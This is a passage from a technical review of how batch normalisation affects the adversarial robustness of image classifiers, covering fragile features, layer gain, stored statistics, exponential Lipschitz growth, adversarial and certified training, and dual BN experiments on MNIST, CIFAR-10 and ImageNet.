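Replacing weight decay with batch normalisation lowered accuracy under attack by 79 points, even though clean accuracy was about 98% in both cases. A single normalised layer was enough to cause most of this loss.

The table also shows that regularisation can remove much of the vulnerability. Weight decay raised the normalised network's accuracy under attack by 58 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 2 points. Weight decay also made robustness independent of image size. Without weight decay or batch normalisation, accuracy under attack fell from 66.7% at 28 × 28 pixels to 47.6% at 84 × 84. With weight decay, it was 87.9% at both larger sizes.

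### Useful features that are easy to perturb

Benz and colleagues explain the loss of robustness by what the network learns. They treat a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if $y f(x)$ is positive on average, so that it helps to predict the label. It is robust if this remains true under the worst allowed perturbation:

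$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some }\gamma>0 .$$

Benz and colleagues propose that batch normalisation makes a network rely more on non-robust features, which would both raise its clean accuracy and lower its robustness. These features help the network classify images, but an attack can erase them. An example is a faint texture that is more common in pictures of cats than of dogs.

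Their most direct test used artificial training sets. In one, only the images' non-robust features matched the labels. A ResNet-18 without batch normalisation never did better than guessing on this set, while one with it began to learn after about 25 epochs. In another set, each image's robust features indicated one class and its non-robust features another. The network with batch normalisation first followed the robust features, reaching about 80% agreement with them, and then switched to the non-robust ones. The network without it followed the robust features throughout.

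This may be partly because networks without batch normalisation are harder to train and faint patterns are hard to learn. But the network without batch normalisation did train successfully on the dataset with conflicting features, so a general failure to train does not explain which features it used.

They also wanted a measure of robustness that does not depend on accuracy. They took the gradient of the loss at an image and at a slightly noisy copy of it, and computed the cosine of the angle between the two:

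$$\frac{\nabla L(x)\cdot\nabla L(x+\nu)}{\|\nabla L(x)\|\,\|\nabla L(x+\nu)\|}.$$

A similarity near 1 means that the loss is almost linear around the image. Throughout ordinary training, the similarity was much lower with batch normalisation than without it. It was also lower than in a network that replaced batch normalisation with special starting weights and had nearly the same clean accuracy. When Benz and colleagues added a loss term that raised the similarity, robust accuracy improved greatly.

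Gradient similarity is an imperfect guide to which features a network uses. For a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient always points along the weight vector, so the similarity is 1. Yet Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s had an error rate of 99% under attack. The artificial training sets are therefore stronger evidence than the gradients.

Layer, instance and group normalisation had similar effects to batch normalisation. Under a Euclidean attack of size 0.25 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 29.2% without normalisation, 9.2% with batch normalisation, 10.8% with instance normalisation, 7.2% with layer normalisation and 6.4% with group normalisation. Only batch normalisation computes statistics across different images, so this mixing cannot be the main cause of the vulnerability.

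Benz and colleagues' results also limit the case against batch normalisation. When they trained networks only on adversarial images, batch normalisation made no difference to gradient similarity or robust accuracy. They attribute this to adversarial training discarding non-robust features anyway.

### The gain of the layer

At test time, batch normalisation scales each channel by a fixed gain of $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}$. If the stored standard deviation $\sigma$ is smaller than the learned scale $\gamma$, the layer enlarges any perturbation that reaches it.

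A calculation for a plain ReLU network with random weights shows how this can accumulate. If the signals leaving one normalisation layer are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the ReLU sets the negative half to zero and reduces the standard deviation to 0.58. The weights mix the signals without changing their average spread, and the next normalisation layer, with $\gamma=1$, multiplies them by $1/0.58\approx1.71$ to restore a standard deviation of 1. A small perturbation loses the half of its entries where the ReLU is inactive, which multiplies its length by 0.71. Normalisation then multiplies it by 1.71, so the perturbation grows by a factor of 1.21 per layer. It is 6.8 times as large after 10 layers and 46 times as large after 20, while the clean signals keep the same spread.

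This agrees with a mean-field analysis, cited by Galloway and colleagues, in which Yang and colleagues found that batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially with depth in untrained networks. The growth need not compound in the same way once training changes $\gamma$ and $\sigma$, or in residual networks, where De and Smith showed that normalisation makes each block start as a small correction to its input.

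The gain also differs between channels, which may connect it to Benz and colleagues' account. If one channel has a standard deviation of 1 across images and another has 0.1, a perturbation that shifts both by 0.05 moves the first by 5% of its usual spread and the second by 50%. Batch normalisation gives both channels the same spread, so later layers can use the second as easily as the first. Without it, the network would need weights ten times as large for the second channel, which weight decay discourages.

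Limiting the size of the weights does not prevent this amplification, because the normalisation layer can compensate. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, capped the spectral norm of convolutional layers, which is the largest factor by which a layer can lengthen any input. In a small network on MNIST, tightening the cap increased the gain of the following normalisation layer. In a ResNet-18 with every convolution capped at 1, a convolution and its normalisation layer together still had a norm far above 1.

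These compensating gains had a clear cost. The table shows the ResNet-18's accuracy with the convolutional and fully connected layers capped at 1.

| | With batch normalisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| MNIST, PGD | 47.9% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 95.3% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 24.5% | 41.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation and no caps scored 22.2% under the same attack, so capping the other layers but not the normalisation layers gained only about 2 points. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny therefore proposes capping each convolution together with its normalisation layer, and reports that this can increase robustness without lowering accuracy. Capping the two separately would be stricter than necessary, because the norm of the pair can be much smaller than the product of their norms.

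### Stored averages that do not fit attacked images

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, attribute the vulnerability to the average channel means and variances that batch normalisation stores during training. These averages come from clean images, but an attack shifts the activations inside the network. In a trained ResNet-20, the channel means and variances for attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer matched the stored ones, and the mismatch tended to occur in the same channels from batch to batch.

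They then replaced the stored averages with averages over the test batch and left every learned parameter unchanged. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a ResNet-20 on the other datasets.

| Dataset | Attack size | Clean, stored | Clean, batch | PGD, stored | PGD, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 7.7 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 23.1 | 46.6 |
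| CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 68.9 | 58.7 | 7.3 | 18.5 |
| ImageNet | 0.008 | 62.7 | 63.5 | 4.4 | 19.0 |

These gains are a weak basis for a defence. A batch average can cancel a shift only if most of the batch shares it. If an attacker alters one image in a batch of 100, the batch mean moves by only a hundredth of that image's shift. The method also needs large batches at test time, as Awais and colleagues acknowledge, and it lowered clean accuracy by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 points on CIFAR-100. They propose a different normalisation layer, RobustNorm, for this reason.

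Replacing the stored averages with batch averages changes the function that the network computes, so perturbations designed for the original network would be less effective against the modified one even if it were no more robust. A fair test has to attack the network with its batch averages in place and let the attacker choose all the images in the batch jointly.

The mismatch can explain only part of the vulnerability. Layer, instance and group normalisation store no averages, yet Benz and colleagues found them about as harmful as batch normalisation. The gain from using batch averages was also much smaller in a 16-layer VGG network, a design that predates batch normalisation. Its accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 rose only from 53.7% to 57.6%.

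In *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025) try to estimate the averages better. They use the classical result that, when many means are estimated at once, pulling the estimates towards a common point lowers their total squared error. Their layer shrinks the channel means towards zero and adds a small multiple of the geometric mean of all the variances to each channel's variance. They proved that shrinkage still reduces the error under adversarial perturbations, which they model as zero-mean random noise independent of the data. Real attacks do not fit this model, because the attacker chooses the perturbation to suit the image and the network.

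With batches of 64 and $\epsilon=0.03$, shrinkage raised a ResNet-9's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 0.2% to 32.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 81.7% to 80.8%.

Ivolgina and colleagues suggest that the larger variance estimate makes the network smoother by lowering the layer's gain, but their formula makes this unlikely. For a layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 positions and a batch of 64 images, the multiple of the geometric mean is at most 0.00006, which lowers a typical channel's gain by about 0.002%. Shrinking only the means does not change the gain, yet it raised accuracy under PGD to 13.7%.

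More accurate batch statistics do not seem to remove the vulnerability either. Larger training batches also improve the estimates, but in Galloway and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, normalised networks of up to about 25 layers became less robust as batch size increased. Ivolgina and colleagues' gain of 32 points without adversarial training is reason to suspect that the attacks are failing. They tested only two gradient-based attacks, the fast gradient sign method and PGD, so a gradient-free attack such as Square would be an important check.

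### Exponential growth with depth

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that batch normalisation can make a network's Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth even if no other part of the network enlarges anything. Their network has no activation functions, and its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve lengths. The input is a whole batch, written as a matrix $X$ with one row per example and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies this matrix by its weights and rescales every column to length 1. (The main proof leaves out the subtraction of the mean, but the result also holds with it.)

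The proof compares two batches that are almost identical but have different ranks. The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent columns. For example, two features might be exactly equal in batch $Y$ but differ very slightly in batch $X$. An orthogonal matrix can replace the two features with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. If the difference in $X$ then has length 0.01, normalisation enlarges it a hundredfold to 1, while the difference in $Y$ is zero and stays zero under any rescaling.

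Soleymani and colleagues build the general argument in three steps:

1. At every layer, some orthogonal matrix makes the columns of $X$ point in more evenly spread directions, by at least a fixed factor. They choose these matrices one after another, so after $m$ layers even a batch that began exponentially close to losing a rank has well-spread columns.
2. The columns of $Y$ remain dependent at every depth, because each layer only mixes and rescales them.
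3. A matrix with dependent columns cannot be close to one with well-spread columns, so the two outputs are at least a constant distance apart. The inputs were exponentially close, so the ratio of the two distances grows exponentially with $m$.

Because robustness also depends on the margin, Soleymani and colleagues add a linear classifier whose boundary lies halfway between the two outputs. The clean input's margin then does not shrink with depth, yet an exponentially small perturbation changes the decision.

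The guaranteed growth is slow at practical depths. The constants in the proof give a rate of at most 6.7% per layer for two features, and a lower bound of about 18 for a 50-layer network. The actual constant can be much larger, as the example with the sum and difference shows.

The result also depends on weights chosen to separate one particular pair of batches. In simulations with two features, the distance ratio for the constructed pair grew exponentially with depth, as predicted. For random pairs of nearby inputs in the same network, the median and 95th percentile of the ratio hardly changed. The instability is therefore rare even in networks built to have it, but it could still be dangerous because an attacker does not search at random.

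The theorem is also limited because it uses the statistics of the current batch. At test time, each normalisation layer instead multiplies by a fixed gain, so a perturbation cannot change the scaling. Large fixed gains can still amplify perturbations, but the argument about rank does not carry over directly.

Soleymani and colleagues looked for signs of the mechanism in a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10. They treated each image as a matrix of pixels and added four kinds of noise with equal energy. The first changed only the image's singular values, which are the strengths of the row and column patterns that already make up the image. The other three added independent noise to every pixel, a random offset to each row, or a random offset to each column. Changing the singular values did much less damage than adding any of the other kinds of noise.

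This fits the prediction that new patterns are more harmful than changes to existing ones, but the link to the theorem is loose. The proof uses the rank of a batch of examples, while the experiment uses the rank of one image's pixels. Row and column offsets also barely raised the images' effective rank, yet they were far more harmful than noise confined to the existing patterns. The ResNet-56 test had no matching network without batch normalisation, so it cannot show that normalisation caused the difference. Tests of smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST did include such controls. The normalised networks often stayed accurate under slight noise, but as it increased they failed more abruptly than the controls, which declined gradually.

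The harm from batch normalisation did not increase with depth in Galloway and colleagues' VGG networks on CIFAR-10. It should have if exponential growth with depth were the main cause of vulnerability in practice. In a series with longer training and a higher initial learning rate for the normalised networks, batch normalisation reduced accuracy under PGD by 15 points at 8 layers, 10 at 11 layers and 12 at 13 layers. Normalised networks with 13, 16 and 19 layers scored 28.5%, 28.9% and 30.0%.

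## The case that batch normalisation helps adversarial training

Most of the evidence against batch normalisation comes from ordinarily trained networks. Adversarial training is a harder optimisation problem, so a layer that makes optimisation easier could help there even if it harms an ordinarily trained network. In *Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization*, Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner (2021) argue that batch normalisation does help adversarial training. When they trained networks on adversarial images alone, it raised both clean and robust accuracy in every comparison.

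### Why adversarial training is unstable

Adversarial training sometimes fails completely, and the network gives every image the same label, as happened with Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) traced the difficulty to the loss surface, the loss as a function of the network's parameters. A small change in the parameters can change which perturbation is worst, which makes the gradient jump.

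Their simplest example has one parameter $\theta$, one input $x=1$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$, which is low when $\theta$ is very negative. If an attacker can move $x$ by up to $\epsilon$, the worst input is $1+\epsilon$ for positive $\theta$ and $1-\epsilon$ for negative $\theta$. Near $\theta=0$, the slope of the loss is half the worst input. Without an attack, the slope is 0.5 on both sides of zero, so gradient descent steadily lowers $\theta$. With $\epsilon=0.6$, the slope jumps from 0.2 on the left to 0.8 on the right. With $\epsilon=1.2$, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the loss is lowest at $\theta=0$, where the model ignores its input.

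For deep networks, Liu and colleagues derived a bound on how much the gradient of the adversarial loss, written $G(\theta)$, can differ between two parameter settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$:

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|\le a\,\|\theta-\theta'\|+2b\,\epsilon .$$

The constant $a$ limits how fast the gradient of the ordinary loss changes with the parameters, and $b$ limits how fast it changes with the input. The second term does not shrink as the two parameter settings approach each other, so the gradient can jump by an amount that grows with $\epsilon$.

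In experiments on CIFAR-10, a larger $\epsilon$ made gradients smaller at the start of training, and the network was slow to move away from its initial weights. At the end of training, the gradients were larger and did not vanish. The loss surface was also more sharply curved at that stage, as measured by the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

Adversarial training also tends to produce dead ReLU units, which output zero for every image and so give an attacker nothing to exploit. If all the units in one layer die, the earlier layers receive no gradient and the later layers output a constant. According to Liu and colleagues, this usually happens in narrow networks at large $\epsilon$.

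Batch normalisation makes dead units less likely. It shifts the input of each ReLU to a mean of zero over the batch before adding the learned shift $\beta$, so a unit that is off for some images is on for others. Training can still switch a unit off for every image, but only by making $\beta$ strongly negative.

### Measuring the instability

Sridhar and colleagues blame the instability on the rough loss surface and on internal covariate shift (drift in the layers' inputs). They studied a network with five convolutional layers, one hidden fully connected layer and 17 million parameters. The normalised version had batch normalisation before every ReLU. On every tenth training batch, they recorded the average size of the gradients, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and the mean and variance of the activations in the deepest feature map.

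With batch normalisation, the gradients and the largest eigenvalue were much smaller and stabilised during training. The mean and variance of the activations also oscillated less from batch to batch.

Some of the difference in gradients and curvature may only reflect the size of the weights. If batch normalisation follows a layer, doubling that layer's weights barely changes the output, but it halves the gradient with respect to those weights and quarters the second derivatives. Sridhar and colleagues trained this network without weight decay, so nothing kept the weights from growing. Measuring the gradients and curvature relative to the size of the weights would have been a fairer comparison.

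The evidence about activations has a similar weakness. Sridhar and colleagues divided each curve by its own standard deviation over all of training, so every curve had the same overall variation. The comparison can therefore show that a smaller share of the variation came from jumps between batches, but not that the jumps themselves were smaller.

It is also unclear whether the drift causes the instability. Santurkar and colleagues deliberately added drift in ordinary training, and it did little harm. Sridhar and colleagues suspect that drift matters more in adversarial training, where the updates are larger and the training images keep changing, but they did not repeat that test.

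Theoretical results on smoothness are also mixed. Santurkar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, batch normalisation makes the loss and its gradient change more slowly as the parameters change. Soleymani and colleagues proved that the output of a normalised network on a fixed batch can be exponentially sensitive to its weights as depth grows, even if no weight matrix has a norm above 1. Their result concerns the worst possible weights, whereas Sridhar and colleagues measured the weights that training reached, so both can be right. Still, batch normalisation does not guarantee a smooth loss surface.

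### Training on adversarial images alone

The accuracies are stronger evidence than these measurements. Sridhar and colleagues trained the same convolutional network on PGD images with larger perturbations than those in the test, by 0.1 on MNIST and by 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent with and without batch normalisation.

| Dataset | Test size | Clean, without | Clean, with | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with |
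|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.42 | 99.51 | 98.55 | 98.88 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.40 | 99.44 | 96.91 | 97.45 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | failed to train | 99.49 | failed to train | 94.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 65.05 | 75.52 | 34.54 | 39.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10/255 | 55.78 | 69.11 | 28.49 | 33.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 38.89 | 54.20 | 16.87 | 22.49 |

At the largest perturbation size on MNIST, only the network with batch normalisation trained at all. On CIFAR-10, batch normalisation raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 5 points at every perturbation size. As a share of the unnormalised network's accuracy, the gain grew from 14% at 8/255 to 33% at 16/255, which fits the claim that batch normalisation helps most when training is hardest.

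The gain on CIFAR-10 comes from classifying more images correctly before the attack. At 8/255, 53.1% of the unnormalised network's correct predictions withstood the attack, compared with 52.2% for the normalised one. At 16/255, the shares were 43.4% and 41.5%. The normalised network probably gets some harder images right, and those are easier to attack, so its predictions on the other images may be just as stable. But these results are not evidence that batch normalisation makes a correct prediction harder to change.

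A ResNet-18 showed the same pattern at 16/255. Batch normalisation raised its clean accuracy from 55.84% to 66.44% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.33% to 24.26%. However, batch normalisation made little difference to robust accuracy with TRADES and lowered robust accuracy in mixed-batch training.

Benz and colleagues, by contrast, found that batch normalisation made no difference to robust accuracy when they trained on adversarial images alone. One possible reason is that their unnormalised networks trained better, leaving less for the layer to fix. Sridhar and colleagues' comparison of network sizes suggests that this matters. They trained three convolutional networks on MNIST at $\epsilon=0.3$ and tested them at 0.2 with 200 steps of PGD:

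| Network | Parameters | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 471,000 | 92.90% | 97.04% |
| Medium | 1.2 million | 97.32% | 97.76% |
| Large | 17 million | 97.34% | 97.84% |

Batch normalisation improved the small network by over 4 points and the other two by about half a point each. This brought the small network within 0.3 points of the large unnormalised one, which has 36 times as many parameters. The parameter counts are for CIFAR-10 images, which are slightly larger.

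This result is also relevant to the dispute over width. Mądry and colleagues attributed the failure of small networks to their limited capacity, but a small network may be able to represent a robust classifier that training fails to find. Liu and colleagues make the same point, noting that researchers have obtained small robust networks by pruning large ones. Networks may therefore seem to need extra parameters on MNIST partly because those parameters make training easier.

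### Certified training

Certified training aims for a proof that no allowed perturbation can change the network's answer. Interval bound propagation, the method that requires the least computation, starts with the range of values that each pixel may take. It then computes a range for each unit that is guaranteed to contain the unit's output. Training lowers the loss for the worst scores within the final ranges, usually alongside a loss on clean images. Verified accuracy is the share of test images for which the correct class provably has the highest score under every allowed perturbation. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy, and the accuracy measured under an attack is an upper limit.

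This kind of training is unstable because the ranges can widen quickly from layer to layer. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* that with a common choice of starting weights, a layer with $n$ inputs per unit multiplies the width of the ranges by $\sqrt n/4$. For a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs, that is a factor of 45.

Sridhar and colleagues compared batch normalisation with CROWN-IBP, a method that stabilises training by computing tighter ranges in the early epochs. The table gives verified accuracy for the 17-million-parameter network.

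| Dataset | Test size | Intervals only | CROWN-IBP | Intervals with batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 91.25% | 92.98% | 93.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 43.34% | 47.13% | 46.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 25.26% | 26.50% | 27.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10/255 | 19.74% | 23.12% | 24.35% |

Batch normalisation improved on plain intervals in all four rows and did slightly better than CROWN-IBP in three. It was also much faster, taking 1.2 hours on CIFAR-10 compared with 5.4 hours for CROWN-IBP.

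Shi and colleagues ran a similar comparison five times with a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. After 160 epochs, the average verified accuracy was 30.57% without batch normalisation and 32.99% with it on every layer. Normalising only the convolutional layers gave 30.79%, so most of the gain depended on normalising the hidden fully connected layer. With only 70 epochs, full normalisation raised verified accuracy by 0.3 points, and normalising only the convolutional layers lowered it by 0.9 points.

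Shi and colleagues also link the benefit to dead units, which are off throughout their range. Interval training favours these units because they output exactly zero, which keeps the later ranges narrow. Batch normalisation moves the centres of the ranges towards zero, which leaves more units active.

*CTBENCH* (2024), a software library and benchmark for certified training, includes batch normalisation as a standard component and computes the layer's averages from clean images only. It also identifies errors in earlier code that make published results harder to compare. Some programs computed the averages over fragments of a batch, and others changed them partway through a training step.

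### Training only the normalisation layers

Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, tested how much robustness the normalisation layers can provide by themselves. They trained a ResNet-20 normally on CIFAR-10, then froze everything except the batch normalisation layers, which hold 0.15% of the parameters, and continued with adversarial training. They also adversarially trained only these layers in a network whose other weights stayed at their random starting values. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images, with AutoAttack at 8/255.

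| What adversarial training changed | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Stored averages only | 93.7% | 0.4% |
| $\gamma$ and $\beta$ only | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| Stored averages, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| The same, on random features | 56.7% | 2.0% |
| The whole network | 82.3% | 41.6% |

Adjusting only the normalisation layers of an ordinarily trained network gave about 70% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training, so some of the features the network had already learned must have been useful under attack. Walter and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the layers' average gain, and they infer that it switched off some of the fragile features. The gains can therefore suppress a perturbation as well as amplify it. Full adversarial training still gave robust accuracy 12 points higher, which they attribute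 to robust features that ordinary training does not learn.

The second row is evidence against Awais and colleagues' view that unsuitable stored averages cause much of the vulnerability. Walter and colleagues replaced the stored averages with ones from attacked images and then attacked the modified network directly, and it had almost no robustness. Awais and colleagues had reported large gains from changing the averages, but they used a weaker attack and averages that depended on the test batch.

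The 2% accuracy on random features is harder to interpret, because it may reflect a failure of training as well as the limits of random features. A network that gives every image the same label would score about 10% under any attack, and adversarial training could have produced such a network by setting the gains to zero.

These experiments did not include a network without batch normalisation. At test time, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ alone can give each channel any multiplier and shift, and a network without normalisation could have the same two parameters per channel. Updating the averages as well doubled robust accuracy, but it cannot have let the network compute any new functions, so it must have made training easier or kept the test-time averages consistent with those in training.

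Zeise and Vlaar (2025), in *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, also studied the effect of training the normalisation layers differently from the rest of the network. They used partial adversarial training, including partial adversarial pre-training, and examined how the effect depends on other design choices. The effect is "outsized" relative to the layers' size, which is typically less than 0.2% of a network's parameters, according to Vlaar's summary of the work. This supports giving these layers their own training settings, but it does not settle whether a network should have the layers at all. Soleymani and colleagues cite the same work as evidence to be explained by the instability of normalised networks.

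### Whether another stabiliser would do as well

Sridhar and colleagues' comparisons on adversarial images unfairly favour batch normalisation because the networks without it had nothing in its place. For example, they removed the layers from the ResNet-18 without adding anything like De and Smith's adjustable multipliers. They also used the same learning rate for both versions of each network, although unnormalised networks often need a lower one. The large convolutional network had no weight decay, which made ordinarily trained networks much more robust in Galloway and colleagues' experiments.

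Starting with a small $\epsilon$ and raising it gradually is known to stabilise adversarial training. Liu and colleagues did this on MNIST with LeNet, a small convolutional network whose standard design has no batch normalisation. At $\epsilon=0.4$, the value at which Sridhar and colleagues' unnormalised network failed, LeNet trained successfully even with a constant $\epsilon$. Raising $\epsilon$ gradually increased its accuracy under Square Attack from 80.4% to 83.2% and made training work over a wider range of learning rates. The failure in Sridhar and colleagues' experiment therefore probably depended on the network and its training settings as well as on the lack of batch normalisation.

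The certified results are a better test, because $\epsilon$ increased gradually for each network both with and without batch normalisation. Batch normalisation still helped, so it can add to the stabilising effect of increasing $\epsilon$ gradually. But CROWN-IBP achieved most of the same improvement without batch normalisation on MNIST and at the two larger CIFAR-10 perturbation sizes, and a larger improvement at 2/255.

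There is therefore good evidence that adversarial training needs some form of stabilisation, and that batch normalisation provides it effectively with little extra computation. The evidence on whether batch normalisation is better than the alternatives is much weaker. Wang and colleagues got higher accuracy with normaliser-free networks, but they used mixed-batch training, which puts batch normalisation at a disadvantage.

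## Clean and adversarial images sharing one set of statistics

Batch normalisation raised robust accuracy when Sridhar and colleagues trained networks on adversarial images alone, but lowered it when they added clean images. In a mixed batch, each normalisation layer computes one mean and one variance for both kinds of image, and many researchers have blamed this for the lost robustness. Later experiments suggest that the shared statistics cause only part of the loss.

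### Removing the clean images

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) recommended batch normalisation for adversarial training on ImageNet, with clean and adversarial images in the same batch. Xie and Yuille trained a ResNet-152 this way, giving both kinds of image equal weight. Its accuracy was 20.9% under a 2,000-step attack of size 16/255 that pushed each image towards a random class. They then kept the adversarial images and removed a growing share of the clean ones. With no clean images left, accuracy under attack was 39.2%.

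The true difference may be larger, because accuracy was still falling as the attack took more steps for the networks trained with clean images, but had levelled off for the network trained without them.

Removing the clean images also puts the whole loss on adversarial images, which could raise robustness in any network, so this comparison alone cannot show that batch normalisation is responsible.

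### The two-domain hypothesis

Xie and Yuille proposed that clean and adversarial images come from two different domains, meaning that their signals inside the network are distributed differently. A single mean and variance would then describe neither group well.

Suppose that in one channel the clean images have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the adversarial images a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. With equal numbers of each, the pooled mean is 2. The pooled variance is the average of the two variances plus the squared distance from each group's mean to the pooled mean:

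$$\frac{1^2+2^2}{2}+1^2=3.5 .$$

The pooled standard deviation is therefore 1.87. Before the learned scale and shift, the layer's output has these means and standard deviations:

| | Normalised with own statistics | Normalised with pooled statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | mean 0, deviation 1 | mean −0.53, deviation 0.53 |
| Adversarial images | mean 0, deviation 1 | mean 0.53, deviation 1.07 |

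If the values are Gaussian, a ReLU placed directly after the layer lets through half of each group when the statistics are separate. With pooled statistics, it lets through 16% of the clean values and 69% of the adversarial ones.

To test the hypothesis, Xie and Yuille gave the network separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images and shared all the other weights, a design called mixture BN or dual BN. With the adversarial layers, the network scored 38.3% under attack, almost as high as the network trained without clean images. With the clean layers, it classified 79.3% of clean images correctly, slightly more than a network with ordinary training. The stored means and variances also differed greatly between the two sets and were larger for adversarial images.

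They also replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which never pools statistics from clean and adversarial images. With mixed training, this network scored 39.0% under attack.

With perturbations of 8/255 on ImageNet, however, a network with a single set of batch normalisation layers stayed robust under strong attacks even though its training included clean images. Xie and Yuille suggest that smaller perturbations leave the clean and adversarial domains closer together.

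The hypothesis is incomplete, because unequal means and variances do not by themselves explain why a network would fail. A network without normalisation also applies the same operations to both kinds of image. Unequal statistics could directly harm the network if the training code passed clean and adversarial images through it in separate batches. Batch normalisation would then use each group's own statistics in training but pooled averages at test time. Xie and Yuille's original network did not have this mismatch, because it was trained on mixed batches.

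### The same comparison on CIFAR-10

Sridhar and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments at 16/255 separate the effect of batch normalisation from that of the clean images. The table gives accuracy in per cent with and without the layer.

| Training | Clean, without | Clean, with | AutoAttack, without | AutoAttack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images only | 55.84 | 66.44 | 21.33 | 24.26 |
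| TRADES | 67.26 | 70.42 | 17.34 | 17.18 |
| Mixed batches | 81.07 | 51.34 | 16.47 | 12.46 |

Training on both clean and adversarial images, rather than adversarial images alone, lowered robust accuracy by 4.9 points without batch normalisation and by 11.8 points with it.

Adding clean images to the training should improve clean accuracy. It did so by 25 points without batch normalisation, but with batch normalisation clean accuracy fell by 15 points. Robust accuracy fell too, so this cannot be an ordinary trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. A mismatch between the statistics used in training and at test time could explain the drop in clean accuracy.

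Sridhar and colleagues suggest normalising both clean and adversarial images with the statistics of only one group, during training and in the stored averages. Certified training with interval bounds already does this with the clean statistics, and batch normalisation helped there even though the loss includes clean images. Sridhar and colleagues had not yet tested the idea on mixed batches.

### Statistics or scale and shift

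Giving each kind of image its own batch normalisation layers (dual BN) separates the means and variances as well as the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, separated only the scale and shift. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 4/255 with mixed batches. Robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training when the clean and adversarial images shared all four parameters. When they shared only the means and variances, robust accuracy was over 34%, matching dual BN.

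Layer and group normalisation failed in the same way when clean and adversarial images shared their parameters, and using separate scales and shifts for each kind of image fixed both. This contradicts Xie and Yuille's result for group normalisation. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their stronger attack, which is designed to cause any error instead of one particular wrong answer.

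Their vision transformer is even stronger evidence because it contains no batch normalisation. After mixed training with all parameters shared, it had 82.37% clean accuracy and no robustness. They then gave clean and adversarial images separate versions of the classification token, a learned vector of 768 numbers that the network processes along with the image. The other 86 million parameters stayed shared. With the adversarial token, robust accuracy was 49.87%. Training on adversarial images alone gave a higher robust accuracy of 56.19%.

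Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tested each kind of separation on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The table gives the percentage accuracy when the network used the adversarial version of whatever was separated.

| Statistics | Scale and shift | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
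| Shared | Shared | 88.06 | 7.03 | 93.70 | 0.48 |
| Separate | Separate | 82.77 | 46.19 | 61.84 | 23.14 |
| Shared | Separate | 81.86 | 44.63 | 60.02 | 23.43 |
| Separate | Shared | 85.49 | 42.96 | 55.91 | 10.64 |

Separating only the scales and shifts gave about the same robustness as full dual BN at both attack sizes. Separating only the statistics was nearly as good at 8/255, where it raised robust accuracy from 7% to 43%, but much worse at 16/255. The statistics therefore matter, but separating them is not necessary. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) similarly found that, in adversarial training with simple and heavily altered images, separating either the statistics or the parameters worked, and separating both worked best.

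The network in the first row, with everything shared, scored 29.86% under ten-step PGD at 16/255, close to dual BN's 31.67%. Only AutoAttack showed that it had almost no robustness. The network may have learned to recognise the perturbations it met in training and treated everything else as clean, which would fit these figures. It also kept a very high clean accuracy, whereas Sridhar and colleagues' mixed-batch network lost much of its clean accuracy at the same attack size. Robustness suffered in both cases but in different ways, so details of the training code probably matter.

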